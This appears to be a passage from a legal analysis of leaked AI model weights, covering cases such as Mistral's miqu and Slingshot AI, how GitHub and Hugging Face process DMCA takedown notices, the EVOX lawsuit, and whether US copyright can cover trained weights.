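Mistral, a French developer, handled its leak differently. On or about January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a language model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Testers found the model unusually good. On one benchmark it beat every language model except OpenAI's GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Users suspected that it came from Mistral, partly because it used Mistral's prompt format.

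Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak within days. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized, watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, and had since moved on to better ones.

Mensch also opened a pull request, a proposed change that a repository's owner can accept or ignore, on the model's Hugging Face page. He titled it *Might consider attribution* and included no text underneath. Users were delighted, and one called it the funniest pull request of all time. Some pressed Mensch to publish the full-precision version as well, since the model was already out. Another user was angry at them for cheering over a stolen model, and argued that a game company in Mistral's position would have sent DMCA notices and possibly sued.

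Mistral does not seem to have asked for a removal. The page was still up when VentureBeat reported Mensch's confirmation, and The Decoder wrote that the company appeared to have no plans to have it taken down. Hugging Face's index contains no request from Mistral through July 2024, but this is only moderate evidence because the index has gaps and Hugging Face was still updating the collection in 2026. There is no known account of a later request, and a reversal would have attracted attention because Mistral had joked publicly about the matter.

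The only known call for removal came from a user who, in a report titled *Ethical issue(s)*, proposed that Hugging Face take the model down unless the uploader explained its origin. The user cited respect for what Mistral had given to open-source AI and wanted to avoid a precedent that might discourage other companies. The report had no force under the DMCA because the user was not acting for Mistral. Others replied that they would re-upload the model if it disappeared, or were already sharing it by torrent. One asked Hugging Face to contact Mistral before removing anything, since Mistral did not seem to mind.

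Mistral had several possible reasons for not seeking the page's removal. The model was old, and a fight over it would have damaged the company's goodwill among programmers who used its free models. Users had also made it clear that a removal would fail. Mistral evidently knew which customer the leak had come from, perhaps because of the watermark, and could raise the leak privately with that customer under whatever contract they had signed. There is no public record of whether it did.

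The joking request for credit is not a license, but if Mistral ever brought a copyright claim over miqu, a defendant could cite the thread as evidence that the company had known about the page and tolerated it. Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly" would also weaken any claim that the model was a trade secret.

### Slingshot AI

The clearest later case with a legal response involves Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash. No later than February 2025, its representatives sent Hugging Face a DMCA notice. A Hugging Face staff member, pierric, told the uploader that Slingshot alleged copyright infringement and that Hugging Face had to remove access when it received such a notice. The uploader could send a counter-notice, and Hugging Face would then supply contact details for Slingshot's representatives. This was much closer to the section 512 procedure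 than the SDXL messages were.

According to its page *Access to this model has been disabled*, Hugging Face disabled a repository called ash-llama-1.11.2-GGUF with a reference to a DMCA notice. The account that posted it, mradermacher, mass-produces files in GGUF, a format often used for quantized models. In *Info*, a thread by sin2piusc on one of the account's pages, mradermacher explained that people with a language model could ask for quantized versions of it, and another user counted 5,401 models on the account. Someone who posts that many models may not know that one of them has leaked. The uploader also needs an existing copy to convert, so the disabled repository was probably not the first place where Slingshot's weights appeared.

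How the weights got out is unknown. An outsider may have taken them, an employee may have made a repository public by mistake, or Slingshot may have published the model and then changed its mind. In the last case, the weights would not have leaked, and the dispute would depend on what permission Slingshot had given.

The repository's name also suggests that Slingshot started from Meta's Llama. If so, it was in the same position as Anlatan, which started from Stable Diffusion, and Mistral, which started from Llama 2. Under US law, copyright in a derivative work covers only what its author added, so each company could claim at most the changes its training made to someone else's weights. Those changes are spread across the numbers in the file, and nobody can point to a part that is the company's own work. None of the known notices addresses this problem.

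### The cases side by side

| Model and date | What got out | Right claimed | What the host did | What became of the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Weights that Runway, a co-developer, published | "IP", with no particular right named | Hugging Face flagged the repository | They stayed up, and Stability withdrew its request |
| NovelAI, November 2022 | Weights and source code | Copyright | GitHub contacted repository owners before disabling anything | A file labeled as the leaked model was on Hugging Face about two years later |
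| LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights shared with approved researchers | Copyright or "improper/unauthorized use" | GitHub disabled 403 repositories | Meta's main target, llama-dl, apparently returned after a counter-notice |
| SDXL, probably mid-2023 | Weights | "Alleged intellectual property" | Hugging Face hid one repository and disabled another | One uploader deleted the files |
| miqu-1-70b, January 2024 | Quantized weights shared with customers | None | Nothing | The page was still up days later |
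| Slingshot AI, by February 2025 | Quantized weights, possibly leaked | Copyright | Hugging Face disabled a repository and offered a counter-notice | The disabled repository no longer offers them |

The six cases in the table show what can happen. Hugging Face has hidden files based on a claim that named no particular right. One developer called a model a leak when a co-developer had published it, then backed down. Another developer confirmed a leak and left the files where they were. The table doesn't show how often any of these things happens, so the one withdrawn request out of five can't be used to estimate what share of all such requests are mistaken.

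The main difficulty is that the table can only include leaks that became publicly known, usually because a host published the complaint or the developer spoke about it. If a developer writes privately to an uploader who then deletes the file, nobody else may ever hear of it. The table is therefore likely to be missing quick, quiet removals, as well as leaks that the developer never noticed or did not respond to. The cases it does include lean toward famous models and public disputes.

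For the same reason, we can learn little about whether notices work by comparing miqu with the others. Developers choose when to complain. Meta acted on a model it had announced ten days earlier, while Mistral was dealing with one it already considered old. Any difference in how widely miqu and LLaMA spread could have come from the models' quality, their size, or the number of people who already had them. A fair test would need similar leaks in which something other than the developer's judgment determined whether a notice was sent, and no such set exists.

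Even the absence of a notice is hard to interpret, as a 2026 upload shows. In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face account, burner22, posted what it described as an unfinished model with about 14 trillion weights from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The page recorded 5,846 downloads in a month. There is little reason to believe the description. According to the uploader, the codename "numbat" had been public since Anthropic's source code leaked in March 2026, so anyone could have used it. The uploader also argued that the numbers in the files were consistent with one another, but a forger could invent numbers that pass the same checks. The page listed only the first of the model's 772 parts, which is useless without the rest.

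No legal response from Anthropic has become public. If the upload is a hoax, Anthropic has no copyright in it and could not honestly send a notice. Sending one for a genuine upload would confirm that the file was worth having. Mistral did not face this problem once Mensch had confirmed the leak himself, but a developer whose leaked model is still a rumor has to weigh removing one copy against publicizing all the others.

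## How GitHub and Hugging Face handled the requests

Once a developer sends a notice, the outcome depends largely on the host. Section 512 only outlines the procedure, and GitHub and Hugging Face fill in the rest with their own rules. GitHub has published detailed rules and posts the notices it receives. Hugging Face's takedown rules are only a paragraph long, and its public list of requests ends in July 2024.

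### What GitHub checks

GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* compares the process to passing notes in class. GitHub passes on any correctly written complaint and leaves the two sides to settle its merits. Under this policy, staff did not have to decide in 2023 whether copyright covers LLaMA's weights, or whether llama-dl contained any of them.

If the notice alleges that the entire contents of a repository infringe, GitHub disables it without first giving the owner a chance to fix it. If the complaint concerns only some of the files, the owner gets about one business day to delete or change them. GitHub cannot block a single file, so it used to disable the whole repository in these cases, according to its *A Better DMCA Process*, which introduced the extra day in October 2014. Support staff had often passed messages between the two sides to arrange a fix, and GitHub made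 this practice a rule.

An owner who makes changes must tell GitHub within the day. GitHub confirms them and informs the claimant, who can renew the complaint if the changes are insufficient. If the claimant doesn't respond for more than two weeks, GitHub treats the notice as withdrawn. An owner who missed the message can ask for one more day. This process helps owners whose projects include a few disputed files, but it is little use to those whose repositories contain only a leaked model.

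GitHub may check slightly more than a notice's form. Its transparency site says that before publishing a notice, it blacks out any reported addresses where it was "unable to determine there was a violation". Staff must therefore look at some of the material, though GitHub doesn't explain how closely.

### Claims about copy protection

GitHub is much more skeptical of complaints that a project circumvents copy protection, which a separate part of the DMCA prohibits. The claimant must describe the technical lock, how it controls access to the copyrighted work, and how the project gets around it. Engineers and lawyers then examine the claim. If they cannot tell whether it is valid, GitHub leaves the project up. If they find it valid, GitHub contacts the project's owner before disabling anything, tries again if there is no reply, and offers a referral for free legal advice.

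The best-known circumvention dispute began in 2020, when the Recording Industry Association of America complained about youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub removed the project but restored it after concluding that it did not break the anti-circumvention rule. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, GitHub received 63 circumvention claims in 2020 and 645 in 2025. Some of the growth came from GitHub adding questions about circumvention to its complaint form in 2022, which led many more senders to mark their complaints as circumvention claims.

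If GitHub treated claims over weights the way it treats circumvention claims, it would probably leave the files up, because nobody can yet say with confidence whether copyright covers weights. GitHub says it reviews circumvention claims more closely because they are often highly technical. Section 512 probably matters too, because its takedown procedure covers copyright infringement and does not mention circumvention, so GitHub doesn't risk its safe harbor by taking time over a circumvention claim.

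### The rule for large fork networks

GitHub does not automatically disable forks along with the original repository. Forks belong to other people, who may have changed the contents or have a legal right to use them. Before October 2014, GitHub disabled every fork when it disabled the original. It then began requiring claimants to investigate and name each fork.

GitHub now makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. It may disable the whole network if the claimant states, as Meta's agent did, that they believe all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original, based on a "representative number" of them. GitHub tells claimants that their sworn statement covers this claim, whereas section 512 requires no oath about infringement. But the claimant swears only to a belief, and GitHub does not define "representative number" or require a list of the forks reviewed.

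GitHub understandably wanted an exception. In a November 2026 case, the network had 102,000 forks. At one minute per fork, one person would need 1,700 hours to go through them, and people could make new forks in the meantime. The table compares this case with three others.

| Notice | Subject of the complaint | Repositories in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, March 2023 | A script for downloading LLaMA | 403 |
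| Anthropic, March 2026 | Leaked source code of Claude Code | About 8,100 |
| WeMod, November 2026 | Four files in Wand-Enhancer | About 102,000 |
| Take-Two, November 2026 | A project for running *Grand Theft Auto VI* on PC | 3,007 |

Wand-Enhancer unlocks the paid features of Wand, an app for cheating in single-player games. Web Sheriff, an anti-piracy firm, complained about it on behalf of Wand's developer, WeMod. According to Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub*, the network of forks was so large because the project did not offer a finished program and told users to build their own in a fork. Many of the forks were therefore probably unchanged copies, which makes the claim that most of them infringed to the same extent more plausible than usual.

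GitHub contacted the owners of some or all of the repositories before disabling any. Wand-Enhancer's developer deleted the four files, including from the project's history. The original repository was online when Van der Sar checked, but at least some older forks, which were other users' copies, were still disabled.

The complaint also alleged circumvention, but GitHub did not mention that claim in its published explanation. GitHub said there that it processed one or more of the repositories under its own ban on software that bypasses license checks. It exempts many complaints of this type from its closer review because it considers them straightforward.

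Van der Sar found no larger removal on GitHub than this one. The 2,661 notices that GitHub processed in 2025 covered 47,228 repositories, and this removal affected more than twice as many. A single notice in August 2025 accounted for 9,225 of the 47,228, about a fifth. A few large networks can therefore raise the annual figure even when complaints have not generally increased.

The size of a network is also a poor measure of how many people used its contents, as GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026) notes about the Take-Two notice. People can fork a project without running it, or download it without forking it. Meta's 403 repositories are likewise not a count of LLaMA's users.

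The project Take-Two complained about apparently left users to supply the game files themselves, but Take-Two argued that this did not resolve its objection. The llama-dl script in Meta's complaint similarly fetched the weights from elsewhere. GitHub did not have to decide in either case whether a project can infringe without containing the work.

### The charge of overreach

The removal over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, drew the most criticism. On March 31, 2026, a user noticed that Anthropic had accidentally included the tool's source code in a release. According to GitHub's record, quoted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*, GitHub processed the resulting notice against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories". The notice focused on one repository and nearly 100 named forks, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused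 DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. Anthropic presumably included the sentence about a representative number, since GitHub's rule requires it.

Unlike weights, source code is clearly copyrightable, but many people lost repositories that contained none of the leaked code. One of them was the developer known as Theo, whose fork contained only a small edit he had proposed, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). This probably happened because the leaked copy belonged to the same fork network as Anthropic's own public repository for Claude Code, which many people had forked legitimately. Anthropic soon narrowed its request to the original target and 96 forks, leaving out about 99 percent of the repositories GitHub had disabled.

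Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the excessive removals were "not intentional". Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the incident DMCA abuse and argued that it is "neither OK, nor legal" to send a notice about something that breaks no copyright. He was right that GitHub had disabled repositories with no infringing material, but his claim of illegality is harder to support, because section 512(f) covers only knowing misrepresentation and Anthropic seems to have made an honest mistake. GitHub's check did not catch the error, and one mistaken sentence led it to disable thousands of lawful projects.

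GitHub generally answers such criticism by saying that it designed its policy to protect developers from overreaching and ambiguous requests, and that it aims to keep as much code available as possible "by limiting disruption for legitimate projects". It says less about individual cases. GitHub removed Multi Theft Auto, a modification of an earlier *Grand Theft Auto* game, and restored the repository after Take-Two, the apparent sender of the notice, failed to sue. When reporters asked about the removal, GitHub would not comment on whether the notice was authentic. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* quotes its answer that it had processed the notices "in accordance with our DMCA Takedown Policy". That answer doesn't help someone who objects to the policy itself, and restoration after a counter-notice comes too late for a developer who needs the code right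 away.

### Hugging Face's less formal practice

Hugging Face's content policy covers the whole takedown process in one clause. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in websites' terms, quotes the May 2026 version in *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*. A rights holder emails a notice, and staff check that it meets the legal requirements and "isn't abusive". If it passes, they inform the uploader and disable the material. The clause doesn't give uploaders an extra day to fix the problem, and it has no rule on copies in other accounts. If several users have uploaded a developer's model, the developer will therefore probably have to report each copy.

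The clause differs from GitHub's policy in two other ways. GitHub accepts only copyright complaints through its DMCA process, but Hugging Face invites complaints from anyone who believes that content infringes their "intellectual property rights". This fits its willingness to act on Stability's complaints about SDXL, which didn't specify a right. Hugging Face also gives claimants 14 US business days to take legal action after a valid counter-notice. The statute allows a host to restore the material after 10, so a developer who complains to Hugging Face gets up to four more business days to prepare a lawsuit.

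The clause does not mention public discussions, which were the most distinctive part of how Hugging Face handled the early disputes over Stable Diffusion 1.5 and LLaMA. Public discussion worked well for Stable Diffusion 1.5 because Runway could answer Stability in front of other users before Hugging Face removed anything. It achieved little for LLaMA, where staff asked both sides to comment but Meta did not visibly reply. A company that considers its complaint confidential has little reason to discuss it in public.

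In later cases, Hugging Face staff acted first. They made one SDXL repository private and disabled another, and by the time of Slingshot's notice they were following the statutory steps. The company seems to have moved toward a more ordinary takedown process between 2022 and 2025, though this is based on only four disputes.

Hugging Face can also remove a model under its own content policy when nobody has claimed to own it. The policy prohibits, for example, models designed to break into or disrupt computer systems. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks in October 2026 but left similar ones online, and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. A developer could complain about a leaked model under this policy without proving that weights are copyrightable. But Hugging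 Face has no statutory duty or deadline to act on such a complaint, and its decisions are hard to predict.

### The Hugging Face archive

The index to Hugging Face's public archive of takedown requests has 15 entries, dated June 28, 2022, to July 4, 2024. Three of them involve weights that a developer considered leaked: Stability's disputed request over Stable Diffusion 1.5, NovelAI's request, and Meta's request. Stability's unexplained request of May 2024 could be a fourth.

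Most of the other entries seem to come from people with different concerns. The New York Times and the Pokémon Company each appear once, and a Danish rights organization appears twice. Three entries are listed under the name of a voice-cloning program, so-vits-svc, and the files for two of them mention Xi Jinping. The index gives only a date, a name and a file for each request, so these descriptions are partly guesswork.

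The index is too incomplete to show that a fifth of all requests to Hugging Face concern leaked weights. It omits the SDXL complaints and a request of July 2023, and it ends before Slingshot's notice. It lists only fifteen requests in two years, while GitHub processes thousands in one. GitHub is a bigger site with more material that companies might claim, but the known gaps suggest that missing entries account for some of the difference. The index also doesn't record outcomes, so nobody can use it to calculate how often Hugging Face removes what a claimant complains about.

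### Why a host acts on a doubtful claim

A host that receives a takedown notice for model weights doesn't know whether weights are copyrightable. It keeps its safe harbor if it removes the file, but leaving the file up exposes it to damages if copyright covers the weights. The host often loses almost nothing by disabling one repository, so even a small chance of having to pay damages can outweigh that loss. GitHub thinks that sites like its own would probably never have existed if they had faced that risk for every user.

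The $150,000 maximum for statutory damages applies per work, so 403 copies of one model would not lead to 403 awards. Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, an owner generally cannot get statutory damages unless it registered the work before the infringement began. Meta's notice over LLaMA cited no registration. A developer that had not registered would have to prove its actual losses or the host's profits from the infringement. Losses are difficult to prove, but they could be large if the model was expensive and the developer lost customers because of the leak.

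The *Cox* decision of March 2026 lowered the legal risk for hosts. Until then, a claimant could easily use a takedown notice to prove that a host knew about an infringement. That knowledge is no longer enough to make a host liable under the Court's test, which requires inducement or a service tailored to infringement. GitHub called the ruling "a landmark victory for the open internet", according to TorrentFreak. GitHub's Margaret Tucker summarized it as requiring evidence of intent "to encourage or materially contribute to infringement". Her wording leaves slightly more room for liability than the Court's test.

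TorrentFreak expects GitHub to have more room to side with developers, but not to change its policy fundamentally. There is little sign of that extra room in the largest cases. GitHub applied its network rule to Anthropic's notice, which arrived six days after the ruling, and to those from WeMod and Take-Two, which came eight months later. One reason for caution is that *Cox* doesn't protect a host that infringes directly, which a lawsuit accuses Hugging Face of doing.

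### The EVOX lawsuit

EVOX Productions photographs cars and licenses the pictures to dealers and websites. On July 2, 2026, it sued Stability AI, Runway, Hugging Face and DeviantArt, an online art community, in a federal court in California. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Hugging Face open-source AI platform dragged into AI Copyright Wars* (2026) counted 125 such suits against AI companies in the United States by then. Most of the case concerns the training of Stable Diffusion. EVOX says the training data included at least 103,957 of its photographs, but it does not accuse Hugging Face of direct infringement through training.

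EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) makes three claims against Hugging Face:

- It infringed directly by hosting and distributing Stanford Cars, a collection of 8,144 images that includes 225 of EVOX's photographs. EVOX believes that people have downloaded it at least 90,000 times.
- It contributed to other people's infringement by hosting that collection, and also by hosting Stable Diffusion and other image generators trained on the photographs.
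- It removed or altered information that identified EVOX as the owner, including the names of the image files.

The second claim would let someone who owns part of a model's training data hold a host responsible for the weights, though this case involves no leaked weights. If the claim succeeded, hosts might receive notices over models that their developers willingly share. The evidence in the complaint looks weak under *Cox*. To show encouragement of infringement, EVOX cites Hugging Face's social media post looking forward to Stable Diffusion's release and its description of itself as a platform for open AI, but neither urges anyone to copy a photograph.

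*Cox* does not apply to the first claim because EVOX alleges that Hugging Face itself copied and distributed the pictures. The complaint does not identify who uploaded Stanford Cars, and Hugging Face could argue that a user was responsible. It might normally also invoke the DMCA safe harbor for stored files, but a host qualifies only if it has registered an agent to receive DMCA notices. EVOX alleges that Hugging Face first registered one on April 17, 2025, after people had downloaded the collection more than 5,000 times.

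If EVOX is right about the date, Hugging Face had no safe harbor to preserve when it handled the complaints from Stability, NovelAI and Meta in 2022 and 2023, or Slingshot's by February 2025. Removing the files would still have made sense, because it stopped further downloads and made it harder to accuse Hugging Face of willful infringement.

Hugging Face did not answer EVOX's complaint in time, and EVOX obtained a default against it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. A default is not yet a judgment, and a court can set it aside for good cause. The other defendants asked the court on October 12 to dismiss the claims against them. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) gives the hearing date as January 11, 2027. Stability argues that the contributory infringement claim fails under *Cox* because EVOX cannot show the necessary intent.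 If the court accepts this argument from Stability, which helped create Stable Diffusion, EVOX will find it hard to justify the same claim against Hugging Face, which only hosted the model.

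## Does United States copyright cover trained weights?

United States copyright probably doesn't cover trained weights, but the question isn't settled. As of early December 2026, no US court is known to have ruled on whether a developer holds copyright in a model's weights, and no Copyright Office decision on the point has come to light. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) also finds no settled precedent and considers weights unlikely to qualify. The many lawsuits over AI training instead concern whether developers infringed other people's copyrights. For example, a judge could decide EVOX's whole case against Hugging Face without considering whether anyone holds copyright in Stable Diffusion's weights.

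Any answer has to come from rulings about pictures, telephone directories and computer programs. The Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Henderson and Lemley, who have published the most detailed analysis of weights under US law, see two main obstacles, and a developer has to overcome both. A program sets the weights, so they may have no human author. The weights may also serve only to make a machine work, and copyright doesn't protect purely functional material.

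### Who writes the numbers

Training begins with random numbers. A program shows the model some text, scores how badly the model predicted the next words, and calculates for each weight how quickly the error would rise if that weight rose slightly. This rate is the slope. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

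If a weight is 0.120, its slope is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new value is 0.115. The program does this for billions of weights and repeats the round many thousands of times. People choose the text, the way of scoring errors and the learning rate, but the program calculates the value of each weight.

The Copyright Office has dealt with a similar problem in pictures and text made with AI. Under its 2023 guidance, it will not register what a machine produces automatically "without any creative input or intervention from a human author". It compared a prompt, the written request a user gives a model, to "instructions to a commissioned artist". The person giving the instructions has an idea, and someone or something else determines how the picture looks.

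The U.S. Copyright Office then asked for public comments and received more than 10,000, about half of them on whether AI output is copyrightable. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright does not cover material "where there is insufficient human control over the expressive elements". It finds that, with current technology, prompts alone do not give a person enough control. People who use AI as a tool to assist their own creative work may still qualify for copyright, and the Office wants to judge each case on its facts.

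Henderson and Lemley think this reasoning carries over to weights. They give the example of researchers who trained models to take particular political positions by collecting texts with those views and letting the program adjust the weights until the answers shifted. The researchers controlled the direction of the change but no individual weight. Henderson and Lemley consider the researchers' influence at least as indirect as that of someone writing a prompt.

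### Thaler, Allen and the human author

In the leading court decision on AI and authorship, the federal appeals court in Washington held on March 18, 2025, that a human being must be the author of a copyrighted work. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing an AI system he had built, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author and himself as its owner, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Copyright Office refused. *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment. Declining a case does not endorse the decision below, and Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) points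 out that the Court could still take up human authorship another time.

The decision hurts developers less than it might seem to, because Thaler insisted that the machine was the author, while a developer would name its engineers, or itself as their employer. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* quotes the appeals court as accepting that the author of a work made with AI can be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence"; a developer's engineers do all three.

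But even if such a person can be an author, they are not necessarily the author of everything the system generates. CLL's *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules* says the court left this question open, and a developer would have to win that argument first.

Another case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, may provide part of the answer. Jason Allen asked the image generator Midjourney for a set of pictures, chose his favorite, revised it in Photoshop and applied to register the result. The Copyright Office was willing to register his own changes if he disclaimed the machine-made image underneath. He wouldn't, so it refused the whole application, and he sued. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that supplying ideas and choosing among the results did not make Allen the image's author, however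 much effort he put in. The Office also denies any hostility to AI and says it has registered thousands of works that people created with AI.

The case was still pending in a Colorado federal court in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and no later ruling is known. A win for Allen would greatly help developers, because he would own the result of a process he steered without controlling its details. If he loses, developers can still argue that training a model takes more human creativity than prompting one.

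### The choices people make in training

That argument has some force. A Midjourney user works with a system that other people built, while a developer's engineers design the network, collect and filter the data, decide how much of it should be code or conversation, and choose which behavior to reward. Henderson and Lemley themselves say that preparing the data often takes "significant human effort and decision-making".

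Photography gives developers a good precedent. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde even though a camera had formed the image. The photographer, Napoleon Sarony, had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. An engineer who selects the data and then lets a program record its patterns could claim to do much the same.

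Sarony, however, could foresee roughly what his arrangement would look like, and anyone can see his choices in the photograph. An engineer's choices are not visible in a weights file. Two training runs on the same data with different random starting numbers produce different files, and most of the differences are due to chance. The engineer's choices do show in how the model behaves, but a developer who relies on them would in effect be asking a court to protect the model's behavior, which is close to what copyright leaves free for everyone to use.

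### Methods, systems and merger

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes ideas, procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation from copyright, whatever form they take. A cookbook's author can stop others from copying her prose but not from baking the cake. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are in effect the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. A weight of 0.115 determines how strongly one signal in the network affects another but conveys nothing to a reader.

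Courts have applied this limit to software many times. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court in New York denied protection to the elements of a program that are "necessarily incidental to its function". Later, in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*, a North Carolina court treated a programming language as an idea that anyone may use.

A developer could answer that the defendants in such cases usually copied one functional part, such as an interface, and wrote the rest of their programs themselves, while people who download leaked weights copy the entire file. Henderson and Lemley raise this point against their own view. But if every number in the file is part of a method of operation, copying all of them still takes nothing that copyright protects.

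Developers can also point out that the Copyright Act protects computer programs even though every program exists to make a machine do something. In 1980, Congress defined a program as a "set of statements or instructions" for bringing about a certain result in a computer, and weights may fit that definition. In a discussion of free speech, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares weights to machine code because they serve as instructions to a machine and not to a person. This comparison brings weights closer to the definition of a program, but it also supports the view that they contain only a method.

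The merger doctrine, which the draft reply to Meta over llama-dl also invoked, applies when there is no other practical way to express an idea. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a case about a short program on a printer cartridge chip, an appeals court reasoned that copyright generally does not protect a code sequence that a cartridge must contain for the printer to accept it.

Whether merger applies to weights depends on how broadly a court describes the idea. If the idea is a model that answers questions well, countless sets of numbers express it, and rival developers keep finding new ones. If the idea is the exact behavior of this one model, fewer sets work, but there are still many. In a simple network, someone can swap two units within a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and change the list of numbers without changing any output. A layer of only ten units has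 3,628,800 such orderings. Merger is therefore a weak objection to copyright in weights, but this helps developers only a little. Nobody picks one ordering over another to express something, so the freedom to vary the numbers is not evidence of creativity.

### The comparison with object code

The best precedent for developers on the question of function is *Apple v. Franklin*, which a federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided in 1983. Franklin had copied Apple's operating system programs so that the computer it sold could run Apple II software. Those programs were in object code, the ones and zeros that a processor follows. In the opinion's example, 01101001 told Apple's machine to add two numbers and save the result. Franklin argued that copyright doesn't cover object code, and that an operating system is a method in any case.

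The court rejected both arguments. It held that copyright could protect object code even though people cannot read it, and could protect programs that ran a machine as long as someone else could write different programs that performed the same function. Weights are also unreadable, and other developers can train different models for the same purpose, so this reasoning favors protecting them.

Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a person wrote. Programmers write commands that people can read, such as "GO TO 40", and a compiler converts them into ones and zeros. A court that protects object code is therefore protecting the programmer's writing in another form. Weights have no such original, because they are not a translation of the training program or the training data, the two closest candidates.

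This is a good reply on authorship, but it doesn't answer the rest of *Apple v. Franklin*. A court that accepted a developer's engineers as authors would have trouble dismissing the weights as merely functional, because the Third Circuit protected an operating system in *Franklin*. Henderson and Lemley treat function as a separate reason why a copyright claim over weights would probably fail, but such a claim seems more likely to fail on authorship.

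### Weights as a compilation

A developer could try to get around the lack of protection for individual numbers by claiming the weights as a compilation. Copyright can cover a collection of unprotected items if someone selected or arranged them creatively. The Supreme Court set the limits in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), after Feist copied listings from Rural's telephone directory into a larger one. The Court held that an alphabetical list of everyone with a telephone lacked even the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. It also ruled out protection as a reward for labor, so the amount a developer spent on training would not support a copyright claim.

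The numbers in a weights file do not look like a compilation, since nobody collected them or decided which to include. The training data is a better candidate, because someone did decide what to put in it. Henderson and Lemley are skeptical of this claim too, because developers rarely own the texts and taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and use programs to filter it for quality. At most, a compilation copyright would cover people's deliberate decisions about what to leave out.

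A developer who chose a dataset carefully would not necessarily have rights in the model trained on it. To infringe a copyright in the dataset, the model would have to be substantially similar to it, and a file of numbers seldom is. Some texts may influence the weights heavily and others not at all, and a model can lose all trace of a text after training on enough others. The developer could own only the selection of texts, which does not survive in a form that someone could compare with the original.

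### The case for protection

A defense of copyright in weights would have to show that something the developer owns survives training. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) comes closer to this than any other known work, although it stops short of a full legal defense. It describes training as a way of compressing the training set, so weights relate to the data somewhat as an MP3 file relates to a recording. On this view, if copyright protects the training set, the weights are either a compressed copy of it, with or without loss, or a compressed version of a work derived from it. In both cases, the same copyright would cover them.

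The argument overcomes the objection about similarity, because a compressed file need not look like the original. But it works only if the developer has a copyright in the training set. The paper also leaves open whether the trainers' "role in choosing data, algorithms, and parameters" is enough to make them the weights' authors.

The argument is also risky for a developer to use. The paper applies the same reasoning to every protected text in the training set and concludes that the weights may contain a copy or a derivative of each. If a developer made this argument against a leaker, the authors and publishers who are suing AI companies could use it too.

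Engineers took an interest in the subject well before legal scholars did. *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) argues that trained models could be treated as intellectual property, and calls copyright protection for them "a worthwhile challenge". It develops a technique for hiding a string of bits in a model's weights so that the owner can later recognize a copy, but it doesn't analyze the law. Such a mark can show where a file came from, but not that anyone holds copyright in it. Rural lost its case against Feist even though four fictitious listings, planted in Rural's directory to catch copiers, proved that Feist had copied from it.

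### Works stored inside the weights

Models memorize some of the texts they train on. A developer that owned the copyright in such a text could argue that whoever copies the weights also copies the text, whether or not the weights as a whole are copyrightable. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, think courts applying current law will most likely find a copy inside a model only if the work is easy to extract, though they find this outcome unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has previously represented defendants in cases against Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic.

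The work would also have to be "fixed" in the weights, which means stored stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that weights meet this requirement because they are files on a disk that do not change while the model runs. It adds that filtering a work out of the model's output does not remove it from the file. The paper concerns other people's works, but its reasoning would apply equally to a developer's own.

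Suppose a developer's employee writes a long poem, and the engineers include it in the training data so often that the model reproduces it on request. The poem is copyrightable, and under the test that Lemley and Cooper predict, the weights contain a copy of it. That one poem might be enough for a takedown notice, and the host would have to remove the whole model because it cannot delete the poem from the file. No known notice over leaked weights relies on this argument.

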